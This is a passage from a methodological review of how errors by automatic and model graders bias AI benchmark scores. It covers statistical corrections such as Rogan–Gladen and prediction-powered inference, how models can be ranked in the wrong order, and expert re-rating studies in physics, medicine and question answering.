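The formula requires *s* to be larger than *f*, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the two are equal, the method credits good and bad answers at the same rate, *m* is the same whatever the model can do, and the formula divides by zero. The values of *s* and *f* must also hold for the answers being scored. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate them by having experts judge some answers that the method has already marked.

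When *s* is close to *f*, the denominator is small, so the formula magnifies any error in the numerator. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, an increase in *m* from 42.5% to 44.5% moves the estimate from 50% to 52.7%. With *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.45, the same two-point increase in *m*, from 50% to 52%, moves the estimate from 50% to 70%. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)².

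Low scores, which reassure people in a dangerous-capability evaluation, are especially sensitive to *f*. Suppose a model scores 12.5%, *s* is known to be 0.8, and experts have found that the method credited 5 of 100 unacceptable answers. The best estimate of the true share of acceptable answers is then 10%. But 5 out of 100 is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 2% to 11%, which would put the corrected share between roughly 13% and 2%.

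Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *s* and *f* as well as in *m*. They simulated a grader with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 that marked 1,000 answers, and they used 200 more answers to estimate its error rates. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true share, except near the point where the errors cancel. Their interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

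On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' replies. When GPT-4.1-mini was used to predict these votes, the correction moved the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human figures. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Other uses show what happens when the conditions fail:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. A classifier labelled 65,704 pairs, and a human-checked sample gave a sensitivity of 61/70 and a false-positive rate of 3/94. The correction assumes that both rates hold across all the pairs. If the classifier labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula goes negative and the paper reports zero.
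- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, only three of the items that people had checked were missing from it, so one error rate rested on three cases. Three of the four corrected values came out below zero.
- *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) corrected 35 scores of model graders and got 30 values above 100%. For 28 of them the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so small samples cannot be the explanation.

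The formula gives a value above 100% only if *m* is larger than the assumed *s*, and a negative value only if *m* is smaller than the assumed *f*. If either difference is too large to be due to chance, the assumed error rates do not fit the answers they were applied to.

A wrong assumption can also produce a plausible number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check for defects in conversations between customers and a transaction system. In one batch the check flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Correcting a measured rate of zero cannot give a positive result, whatever the sensitivity. The available sensitivity, about 0.2, also did not match the measured rate, because it was the share of defect patterns that the check caught, and the rate counted single turns of conversation. An evaluator would have the same problem using expert ratings of whole protocols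 to correct marks for individual steps.

### A small expert-rated sample

Another method avoids estimating *s* and *f* separately. The evaluator marks all the answers automatically, has experts mark a random sample, and adds the average difference between the expert and automatic marks on that sample to the automatic score. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference because it treats the automatic marks as predictions of the experts' marks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper and cites eight works since 2024 that apply it to AI evaluation.

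Suppose a model has given 2,000 answers and the automatic score is 42.5%. Experts rate 200 of the answers, chosen at random, and accept 99. The automatic method marked 84 of the same 200 as correct, because it missed 20 answers the experts accepted and credited 5 they rejected. The difference is 15 in 200, or 7.5 percentage points, so the corrected score is 50%.

The automatic marks on the other 1,800 answers make the estimate more precise. The experts' figure for the sample is 49.5%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points as an estimate for all 2,000 answers. The corrected score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, because the automatic marks and the experts' ratings disagree on only 25 of the 200 answers, so the average difference between them varies less from sample to sample than the average expert rating does.

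A refinement called PPI++ weights the automatic marks according to how much they help. In Fiedler's notation, slightly simplified, the estimate is

*Y* + λ · (*m* − *m*₀),

where *Y* is the experts' figure for the sample, *m*₀ is the automatic score on the same sample and *m* is the automatic score on the rest of the test. Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, apart from the detail of whether the sample is counted in *m*. Setting it to 0 ignores the automatic marks. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance, and as *s* approaches *f* that value falls towards 0. A useless automatic method therefore leaves the evaluator with the expert ratings, whereas it makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate explode.

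How much expert work this saves depends on how well the automatic marks predict the ratings. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot replies to predict human votes and found a correlation of only 0.18. With the best λ and an unlimited supply of automatic marks, the variance of a simple average falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, or about 3% here. In the example with 2,000 answers, the corresponding reduction is about 57%.

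The Rogan–Gladen method can give a less precise estimate than the expert ratings alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the method to improve precision, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are truly acceptable. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the method with PPI++ and, by Fiedler's account, finds PPI++ more precise.

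This method's weakness is that it needs expert-rated answers that are typical of the answers being scored. Suppose the evaluator saves money by reusing ratings from an older model whose true share was 20%. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the errors cancel for the older model, so the average difference is zero and the new model's 42.5% stays uncorrected. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still recover 50% if *s* and *f* are the same for both models. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations. As with the audits of failed questions, a sample of only answers marked wrong would bias either method's estimate.

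### How a better model can rank lower

If *s* and *f* are the same for two models, the measured gap is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap, so the models are still ranked correctly. Differential scoring error, in which the rates differ between the models, can reverse the ranking.

Two hypothetical models answer diagnostic questions like the PCR example. Model A often proposes valid causes that the reference omits, such as the degraded enzyme. Model B usually names the textbook cause, which tends to be the reference answer too. The scoring wrongly rejects 30% of A's acceptable answers and 10% of B's, and wrongly accepts 5% of each model's unacceptable answers.

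| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of acceptable answers | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Sensitivity *s* | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate *f* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Measured score | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| Corrected with *s* = 0.80 for both | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own *s* | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Model A is ten points better than model B but ranks below it. With equal false-positive rates, this happens whenever (*s* − *f*) · *a* is smaller for the better model, and here it is 0.39 for A and 0.425 for B. Correcting both scores with the average sensitivity widens B's false lead from 3.5 points to 4.7. Restoring the correct order requires separate error rates for each model, and estimating them requires expert ratings of both models' answers. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between people who used a model and people who did not.

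Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Two model graders scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen. For Gemma's answers, *s* − *f* was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. With separate rates, the interval for the first grader ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points, nearly three times its true size.

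On mathematics questions the models were nearly tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points in Gemma's favour. Both graders scored Gemma about 4 points lower than the other model, with intervals that excluded zero. There was no clear sign that *s* − *f* differed between the models, so even a grader that appears stable can rank the wrong model first when true scores are close. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model, with intervals, and make weaker claims when the rates differ between models or when *s* − *f* is small. When *s* − *f* is as small as it was for Gemma in biology, evaluators would gain more from additional expert ratings than from more elaborate statistics.

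### Reasoning needs its own ratings

These calculations cover only whether answers are acceptable. A lucky guess at the right option is acceptable, so it counts towards *a*. Even a perfect scoring method, with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, would credit it, and no correction to *m* would remove it. We also can't calculate the share of well-reasoned responses from *a*, because some models guess more than others and some well-reasoned responses end with a slip.

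In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the reasoning of nine open models on six benchmarks. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on internal consistency, logical flow, useful steps and factual grounding, and the researchers converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100. They focused on the most confident 10% of each model's responses, measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Among those responses, Phi-4-Reasoning was correct 79.3% of the time and a small DeepSeek model 77.1%, but their reasoning scores were 69.7 and 88.5. Two models tied at 63.6% accuracy on MATH-500 but differed by 16.5 points in reasoning, although the accuracy figure covers all the problems and the reasoning scores cover only the confident responses.

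Such ratings also contain errors. Human annotators rated 500 samples, and GPT-4o-mini's scores were within one point of theirs 78% of the time. That is only moderate agreement, since two people choosing scores at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also saw the correct answer, which may have influenced how it judged the argument.

A grader can reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a human expert preferred one of two sets of advertisements and gave four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both agreed with the expert's choice. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the expert's four, while o3-mini praised the formatting and the emoji and matched none.

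An evaluator can estimate how often a model reasons well by reusing the formulas above with *a* redefined as the share of responses whose reasoning experts would accept. The error rates for marking answers do not apply to reasoning, so the evaluator must re-estimate *s* and *f* from expert ratings of the reasoning in a random sample that includes responses with wrong final answers.

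## What expert re-rating finds

The corrections above rely on expert re-rating, and the results depend on which answers the experts see, what they know about those answers, and whether they are allowed to question the reference answer.

### How to re-rate answers

Experts should judge whether a response is acceptable for the question as asked, preferably before they see the reference. A biologist who has just read "the annealing temperature was too high" may be less willing to accept a degraded enzyme as the answer. Experts also need a way to report a faulty question or reference. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked for such faults before marking any model's diagnosis. Two physicians from the relevant specialty independently read each of 50 hospital admission notes, and a senior colleague settled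 disagreements. They discarded three notes as too ambiguous and then reviewed the reference diagnoses for the other 47.

Experts need to re-rate a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected answers. Suppose an automatic method accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. Experts re-rate 100 from each group, confirming 90 of the accepted answers and accepting 20 of the rejected ones. Scaled to all 1,000 answers, that gives 360 + 120 = 480 acceptable answers, so the true share is about 48%, not the measured 40%. The method accepted 360 of the 480 acceptable answers, a sensitivity of 0.75, and 40 of the 520 unacceptable ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.08.

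Evaluators can oversample doubtful answers for review if they weight the results afterwards. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a blind expert review of 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted, five of which were wrong. The error rate was 27.3% among claims that a second model grader had disputed and 2.2% among claims drawn at random. Disputed claims were rare, so the weighted estimate for all 14,274 accepted claims was 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

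Raters should not know which model wrote an answer or how the automatic method marked it. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) compared three models on 100 textbook cases. They removed model names and characteristic formatting from the responses, labelled them "System A", "B" and "C", and shuffled the cases. Raters can still recognise a model by its writing style, so *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for bias in medical question-answering studies, suggests asking them whether they could identify the AI-generated answers.

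Instructions can also bias raters. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians assessed a GPT-4 model's answers to difficult medical questions. Before the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right according to the answer key. A clinician who knows this may look harder for mistakes.

At least two experts should rate each answer independently, and the evaluator should decide in advance how to settle disagreements. Ulutaş and Pekmezci's raters, two consultants with more than ten years' experience each, first practised together on ten cases. They then discussed any response where their scores differed by two or more points on a six-point scale, or where they disagreed about the diagnosis or safety. If they still disagreed, a third specialist decided.

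Finally, the evaluator reports how often the raters agreed before any discussion. Two raters who accept most answers will often agree by chance, so researchers usually also report kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ulutaş and Pekmezci report 0.80 for whether a diagnosis agreed with the reference. Kappa measures consistency, so two raters with the same misconception can have a high kappa and both be wrong.

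### An early example with factual questions

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues published a detailed re-rating of answers from models that are now long out of date. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 test questions in NQ-Open, a benchmark of short factual questions. Ten of the 12 systems they tested searched Wikipedia before answering. The other two were both InstructGPT answering from memory, once without examples and once after seeing 64 sample questions with answers.

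The systems gave 1,490 distinct answers. Two raters, who could use a search engine, judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it came from the key. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly because a question was ambiguous, asked for one item from a list, or had an answer that changes over time. The reported kappa of 0.73 implies that they would have agreed on about 50% of answers by chance. A third rater decided the disputed cases. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the key and rescored the systems.

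The table shows six of the 12 systems. The last column divides the original score by the new one. If exact matching credited no unacceptable answers, the measured score is *s* · *a*, so this ratio equals the sensitivity.

| System | Exact match | After re-rating | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 0.18 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 0.45 |
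| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 0.78 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 0.69 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 0.74 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 0.73 |

Exact matching recognised nearly three quarters of EMDR²'s acceptable answers but fewer than one in five of those InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples. InstructGPT tended to write long statements, while the reference answers were short phrases. InstructGPT scored 12.6% under exact matching, and correcting that score using the share of acceptable answers recognised for EMDR² would have produced an estimate of only 17%.

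The ranking also changed. EMDR² fell from first to joint second. InstructGPT rose from eleventh to first with examples, and from last to joint fourth without them. InstructGPT with examples led by only 2.7 points, or about eight questions, which is too few to establish which system was best. But the rise of both InstructGPT versions is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

The accepted answers included 493 that did not match the original key. Of these, 50.3% reworded a listed answer. Another 20.6% answered questions with several valid answers. For example, one question asked for a government monopoly in the United States, and the key omitted the Postal Service. A further 15.0% were more or less specific than the key, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. Better matching could therefore have recovered most of the lost credit.

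Kamalloo and colleagues also re-rated answers to 444 older questions whose answer keys were search patterns that allow some variation in wording. Human judgement raised scores on these questions by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points on NQ-Open.

The raters were the paper's own authors, who may have expected exact matching to be too strict. Hiding the source of each answer reduces the risk of bias, but InstructGPT's long answers would have been easy to recognise. Adding accepted answers to the key can only raise scores. One original key wrongly named "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, and a system that gave that answer would have kept its point. The re-rating therefore counted good answers that exact matching had rejected but did not remove credit for bad answers it had accepted. Any such false credit would make the true sensitivities lower than those in the table.

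### Physics and engineering

Re-ratings of answers that require reasoning are more recent, and few of them examine accepted and rejected answers equally. In the largest physics re-rating, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to review questions from their own subfields in six benchmarks. The experts decided whether the question or reference was faulty, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the model was wrong.

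The experts reviewed 152 questions from the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and examinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at these questions, but the experts attributed only four of the failures to the model. In one of the other cases, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the scoring program gave no credit, although this equals the answer in the key, √6*P*/18.

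The researchers removed 57 faulty questions from these benchmarks. If all 57 were among the 152 reviewed, then 91 of the failures, or 60%, were correct answers that the grader had rejected. Most of these rejected answers came from two benchmarks that used rule-based grading. On the third, UGPhysics, a model helped with the grading, and the experts found only three rejected correct answers among 22 failures. Another 18 failures came from faulty questions or references.

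The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the review. The last two columns give each score as a number of questions, which is the percentage multiplied by the size of the test.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Questions credited before | Questions credited after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 | 70.0 |
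| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 | 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 | 47.3 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model received credit for many more questions after the review, so most of the increase came from marking answers differently. On UGPhysics and HLE-Physics (the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*), it received credit for slightly fewer questions, and its percentages rose only because the tests became smaller.

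Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but on these two benchmarks the experts looked for them only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed, so faulty questions on which it happened to match the key stayed in the test. This may have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol over other models. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points, perhaps because Fable had been marked correct on some of the removed questions.

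The experts did not have CritPt's official solutions, so they derived their own. Graded against these, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 questions before anyone changed a question. Its original score on all 70 was 32.3%. The choice of questions can explain little of the increase, because even if all the original credit had come from those 56 questions, the score on them would have been only about 40%. Most of the increase must come from the new solutions or the new grading procedure, but the experts could not check which without the official solutions.

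CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is the clearest case of faulty questions lowering a score. The researchers removed one of its 50 questions and repaired 29 others. With the same grading procedure, the model's score rose by 26 points.

Other sets of questions have far fewer faults. *Physics* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of university-level problems, checked 157 references that two Qwen models had both contradicted with the same answer. Independent derivations confirmed that six of the references were wrong, or about 4%. The same team had already audited the benchmark once and was looking only for wrong references, so the figure is not directly comparable with Ansari and colleagues' results. It does show that when a model disagrees with the reference, the model is often wrong, even if another model gives the same answer.

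*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, comes closer to a balanced re-rating. Two experts in the relevant branch of engineering read each of 144 answers, of which the grader had marked 83 correct, 43 incorrect and 18 partly correct. In eight of the 86 readings of "incorrect" answers (9%), the expert called the answer correct. Partly correct answers were harder to classify. In 36 readings, the experts called the answer fully correct 18 times and incorrect nine times.

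The experts also checked whether solutions had reached the intermediate results, or milestones, that the grader looked for. When the grader had marked a milestone as missing, the experts found in about a third of their readings that the solution's method did not need it. This is direct evidence that a valid solution can lose marks for using a different method from the reference. The grader also gave false credit. In 15 of 98 readings, the experts did not confirm a milestone that it had marked as reached.

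### Medicine

Medical studies that re-rate both accepted and rejected diagnoses appear to be few and small. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases taken from multiple-choice questions, without showing them the options. When simple rules could not mark a diagnosis, a model grader decided which of the original options the diagnosis matched. Two resident physicians then reviewed 35 accepted and 35 rejected diagnoses without knowing the model, the reference answer or the grader's verdict.

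The grader had rarely rejected a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. A review of the rejected diagnoses alone would have found few errors. The result can't be used to correct the models' overall scores, because the sample covered only diagnoses that the simple rules had not settled. The review also could not show how often a reasonable diagnosis outside the list lost credit, because the physicians judged which listed option each diagnosis described.

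In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers wrong, and an oncologist reviewed all 78. The oncologist judged that 15 (19%) were correct, 15 had clinically insignificant errors, and 48 had clinically significant ones. Most of the questions involved finding information in a patient's records, a narrower task than diagnosis.

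*ClinicalBench* (2026) also uses questions about hospital records. One emergency physician reviewed 241 marked answers and rated 44% of the references fully correct and 29.5% plainly wrong. These faulty references accounted for 63% of the cases in which the automatic evaluation wrongly rejected an answer. Some of the errors arose because language-processing software mixed up drugs ordered in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. References written by experts would probably have a lower error rate, and this one is based on a single physician's judgement.

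A strict marking rule can also reject diagnoses that would be useful to a doctor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave four models 40 case descriptions, each of a different disease. Two clinicians marked the main diagnosis without knowing which model had written it. They accepted synonyms but, with two planned exceptions, rejected broader and narrower labels. "Dystonia" was wrong if the reference was "primary hereditary dystonia". Each model also listed five alternative diagnoses, but these did not count towards its score, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 received no credit for a case in which it listed the right disease only as an alternative.

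Li and colleagues call this rule an important limitation, because naming the right family of diseases may lead a doctor to order genetic tests or refer the patient to a specialist. They acknowledge that their scores may therefore understate how useful both models and physicians are. They did not mark the answers again under a looser rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. Three models scored 90% and could gain at most four cases, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.5% and could gain up to 13, so a looser rule could narrow or even reverse the gap. However, if the question asks for a specific disease, an expert may reasonably reject a broad category even if it would help a doctor decide what to do next.

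### Are experts too lenient?

If fluent writing persuades experts to accept wrong answers, re-rating will exaggerate how many good answers the automatic method missed. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) provides some evidence of leniency. It compared a model grader's marks with those of a native Bengali-speaking reviewer on 60 responses to practical questions in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. They disagreed on 17 of 352 items. Thirteen disagreements were about whether the response included a required piece of information, and the reviewer gave the higher mark in 11 of those. Roy concluded that the reviewer had been more lenient than the written standard in seven of the 17 cases, the grader had made errors in three, and the other seven were matters of judgement.

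Experts also miss errors when they do not look anything up. For *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed 834 sections of chatbot responses already suspected of containing errors. Before doing any research, the medical experts found errors in 65% of the sections and the fact-checkers in 47%. After doing research, the reviewers found major and minor errors they had missed on first reading. Experts who mark long answers from memory are therefore likely to accept too many of them.

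But experts do not approve every answer that reads well. The physicians in Fang and colleagues' study rejected nearly a third of the matches that the model grader had accepted. The raters in Kamalloo and colleagues' study rejected 86 of the 301 answers that InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples, including 47 with claims they could not trace to any evidence. These results do not isolate the effect of fluency, because the answers differed in content as well as style. A direct test would have experts rate plain and polished versions of the same claim. Until an evaluator runs such a test, it is safer to have experts judge the final answer separately from the explanation and to give them time to check sources.

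The expert raters in Kamalloo and colleagues' study disagreed with each other on 13.6% of answers, which would be about 41 of InstructGPT's 301 if its answers were typical. Rejecting all 41 would reduce its re-rated score from 71.4% to about 58%, still far above the original 12.6%. The same adjustment would reduce EMDR²'s score from 73.1% to about 59%, only six points above its original 53.2%. Disagreement therefore cannot explain InstructGPT's large gain, but it makes the size of EMDR²'s gain much less certain.

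A third rater helps if the raters make independent mistakes. Two raters who each misjudge 7.3% of answers would disagree on about 13.6% of all answers and both be wrong on about 0.5%. If an equally accurate third rater settled the disagreements, about 1.5% of the final verdicts would be wrong. The error rate would be higher if the raters shared a misconception.

Experts probably agree less about reasoning than about final answers. The two engineers in *EngTrace* agreed on 97% of answers but on 88% of milestones. In medicine, agreement can be much lower. When the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* answered the questions themselves, their answers matched the key only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians gave the answer in the key. The questions may have been too hard or the keys wrong, but many of the clinicians worked in Britain and the questions assumed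 American practice. The researchers had also chosen a difficult set, so the figures do not describe medical questions in general. An evaluator who finds this much disagreement should report the score both with disputed answers counted as right and with them counted as wrong.

### Why agreed answers need checking

Experts' time is expensive, so evaluators often ask them to review only answers that the automatic method rejected. Let *m* be the measured score and *r* the share of rejected answers that experts accept. The revised score is

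*m* + *r* · (1 − *m*),

which can never be lower than *m*. If experts would reject a share *q* of the accepted answers, the revised score is too high by *q* · *m*. In the example with 1,000 answers, reviewing only the rejected ones would give 52%. Reviewing both groups gives 48%.

Failing to check the answers the grader accepted matters most when scores are high. In the Finnish study, accepting the 15 rejected answers that the oncologist judged correct raises the score from 95.3% to 96.2%. But the automatic grader had accepted 1,586 answers, and if 1% of those were wrong, removing them would cancel the gain. The oncologist's review was meant to assess how serious the errors were, and it suits that purpose better than estimating the true score.

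Experts can also save time by reviewing only the cases on which two graders disagree. Before Roy used his model grader, he compared its marks with a human reviewer's on 88 specially written responses. The two agreed on 95 of 99 safety checks, but Roy had required complete agreement. He then mixed the eight disputed responses with 12 on which the two had agreed, and the reviewer re-marked them without knowing which were disputed. Six of the reviewer's original marks changed, all towards the grader's, and agreement on the safety checks rose to 99 out of 99.

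The marks on the 12 undisputed responses did not change, which shows that the reviewer was consistent. Roy acknowledges that this procedure could not find errors the reviewer and the grader shared, since the reviewer would probably repeat them. He therefore reports 95 out of 99 as the untouched result.

Two graders are especially likely to share errors when they use the same reference. Two graders who relied on Epstein's outdated rule for rheumatic fever would both reject the current rule, and no one would review the case. The mathematics study by Mao and colleagues had the same limitation.

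Disagreement is still a useful guide to where errors are. In the cardiology study, disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as randomly drawn ones. But disputed claims were so rare that, by the study's own weighting, they contained only about a third of the estimated errors. The rest were in undisputed claims, although this estimate is based on just two errors in the random group.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, shows one way to include questions where models agree with the answer key in an expert review. After testing 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, the researchers had experts review the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. A verdict required votes from at least three experts, two thirds of whom had to agree on whether the question needed a change. Reviewing the second group can reveal errors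 in the key that all the models match. Because the researchers chose questions from the two extremes, the results cannot give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

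## What further references and rubrics change

Expert re-rating corrects scores after marking errors. Evaluators can also try to prevent those errors by collecting several reference answers for each question, or by marking with a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. Either approach can credit good answers that a single reference rejects. How much it helps depends on how the evaluator combines the references, or on whether the rubric's writer considered more than one solution.

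### How coverage grows

In the PCR example, suppose that half of all qualified biologists would blame the annealing temperature, 30% a degraded enzyme and 20% too little starting DNA, and that all three answers are acceptable. A model gives the same answers in the same proportions, so it should get full marks. The evaluator has one reference answer, from a randomly chosen biologist. The model's answer is the annealing temperature half the time, and it matches the reference in half of those cases, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the score. The enzyme adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the starting DNA 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the model scores 38%.

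For the general case, let *p*ᵢ be the share of experts who would give acceptable answer *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share of the model's acceptable answers that are answer *i*. One expert omits answer *i* with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, and *k* independent experts all omit it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ. If a match with any reference earns credit, the expected share of acceptable answers that earn it is

Σ *q*ᵢ · (1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ),

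summed over all acceptable answers. This is the sensitivity *s* of the earlier formulas, provided that the matcher recognises every rewording. The table gives it for the model above and for two others that always give the same answer.

| References | Same proportions as the experts | Always the annealing temperature | Always too little DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 36% |
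| 3 | 73% | 88% | 49% |
| 5 | 87% | 97% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99% | 89% |

All three models should score 100%. Adding a second reference raises every score but widens the false gap between the last two models from 30 points to 39, and the gap does not return to 30 until the fifth reference is added. A few extra references can therefore make a comparison between models less accurate.

The formula assumes that every reference is acceptable and that the experts answer independently. Experts who learned from the same textbook will repeat each other more often, and an expert who copies a colleague's answer leaves the score at 38%, but one expert who lists all three causes brings it to 100%. The percentages are averages over many questions, since on any single question a given answer is either among the references or missing.

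With one reference and a model that answers as experts do, the formula reduces to the sum of the squared shares, which is the probability that two independent experts give the same answer. An evaluator can therefore estimate this probability by having two experts answer every question and counting the matches. If they match on 60% of questions, a single reference would reject about 40% of such a model's answers. Some mismatches will be mistakes by one of the experts, so the share of good answers wrongly rejected is probably smaller.

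Extra references help little when a task has many acceptable answers. If a question has 20 equally common acceptable answers, scoring against one reference credits 5% of them, against three credits 14%, and against ten credits 40%.

### Lists of accepted answers

The simplest way to use several references is to give a response credit if it matches any of them. Many reference lists contain only different names for the same answer. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) took such aliases from knowledge bases and added them to the answer keys of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Exact-match scores rose on all three benchmarks, and people checked afterwards that the added answers were valid.

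Natural Questions consists of searches people typed into Google, while TriviaQA consists of quiz questions whose answer keys list many aliases. If long lists solve the wording problem, automatic scores should be closer to human judgement on TriviaQA. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) judged the answers of five systems, all now long out of date, to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They applied exact match only to DPR+FiD, an older system that searches Wikipedia and gives short answers. The other four systems wrote longer replies, which counted as correct if they contained any listed answer. The table gives percentages, with sensitivity measured against the human judges' verdicts.

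| System | Natural Questions: automatic | Human | Sensitivity | TriviaQA: automatic | Human | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 85.4 | 73.5 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 71.0 | 78.4 | 90.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.9 |

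The average gap between human and automatic scores is 14.2 points on Natural Questions and 7.9 on TriviaQA. The gap differs much less for DPR+FiD, the only system marked by exact match, at 9.7 points on Natural Questions and 8.0 on TriviaQA. Sensitivity on TriviaQA is nearly the same for all five systems, and human and automatic scores rank them in the same order. On Natural Questions, where sensitivity varies more, DPR+FiD is ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 on automatic scores but four points behind it on human scores.

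Longer alias lists probably explain only part of the difference. Wang, Cheng and colleagues sorted 100 of each system's marking errors on Natural Questions by cause. An alias list can fix errors caused by synonyms, incomplete names such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci", and dates in another format, but few caused by paraphrases of a whole phrase. The fixable causes account for 70% of the errors for DPR+FiD and 34% for ChatGPT-4. If the benchmarks differed only in list length, the share of good answers that the method missed should fall most for DPR+FiD. Instead, it fell by about a third for DPR+FiD, from 14.6% to 10.0%, and by more than half for ChatGPT-4, from 21.9% to 9.4%.

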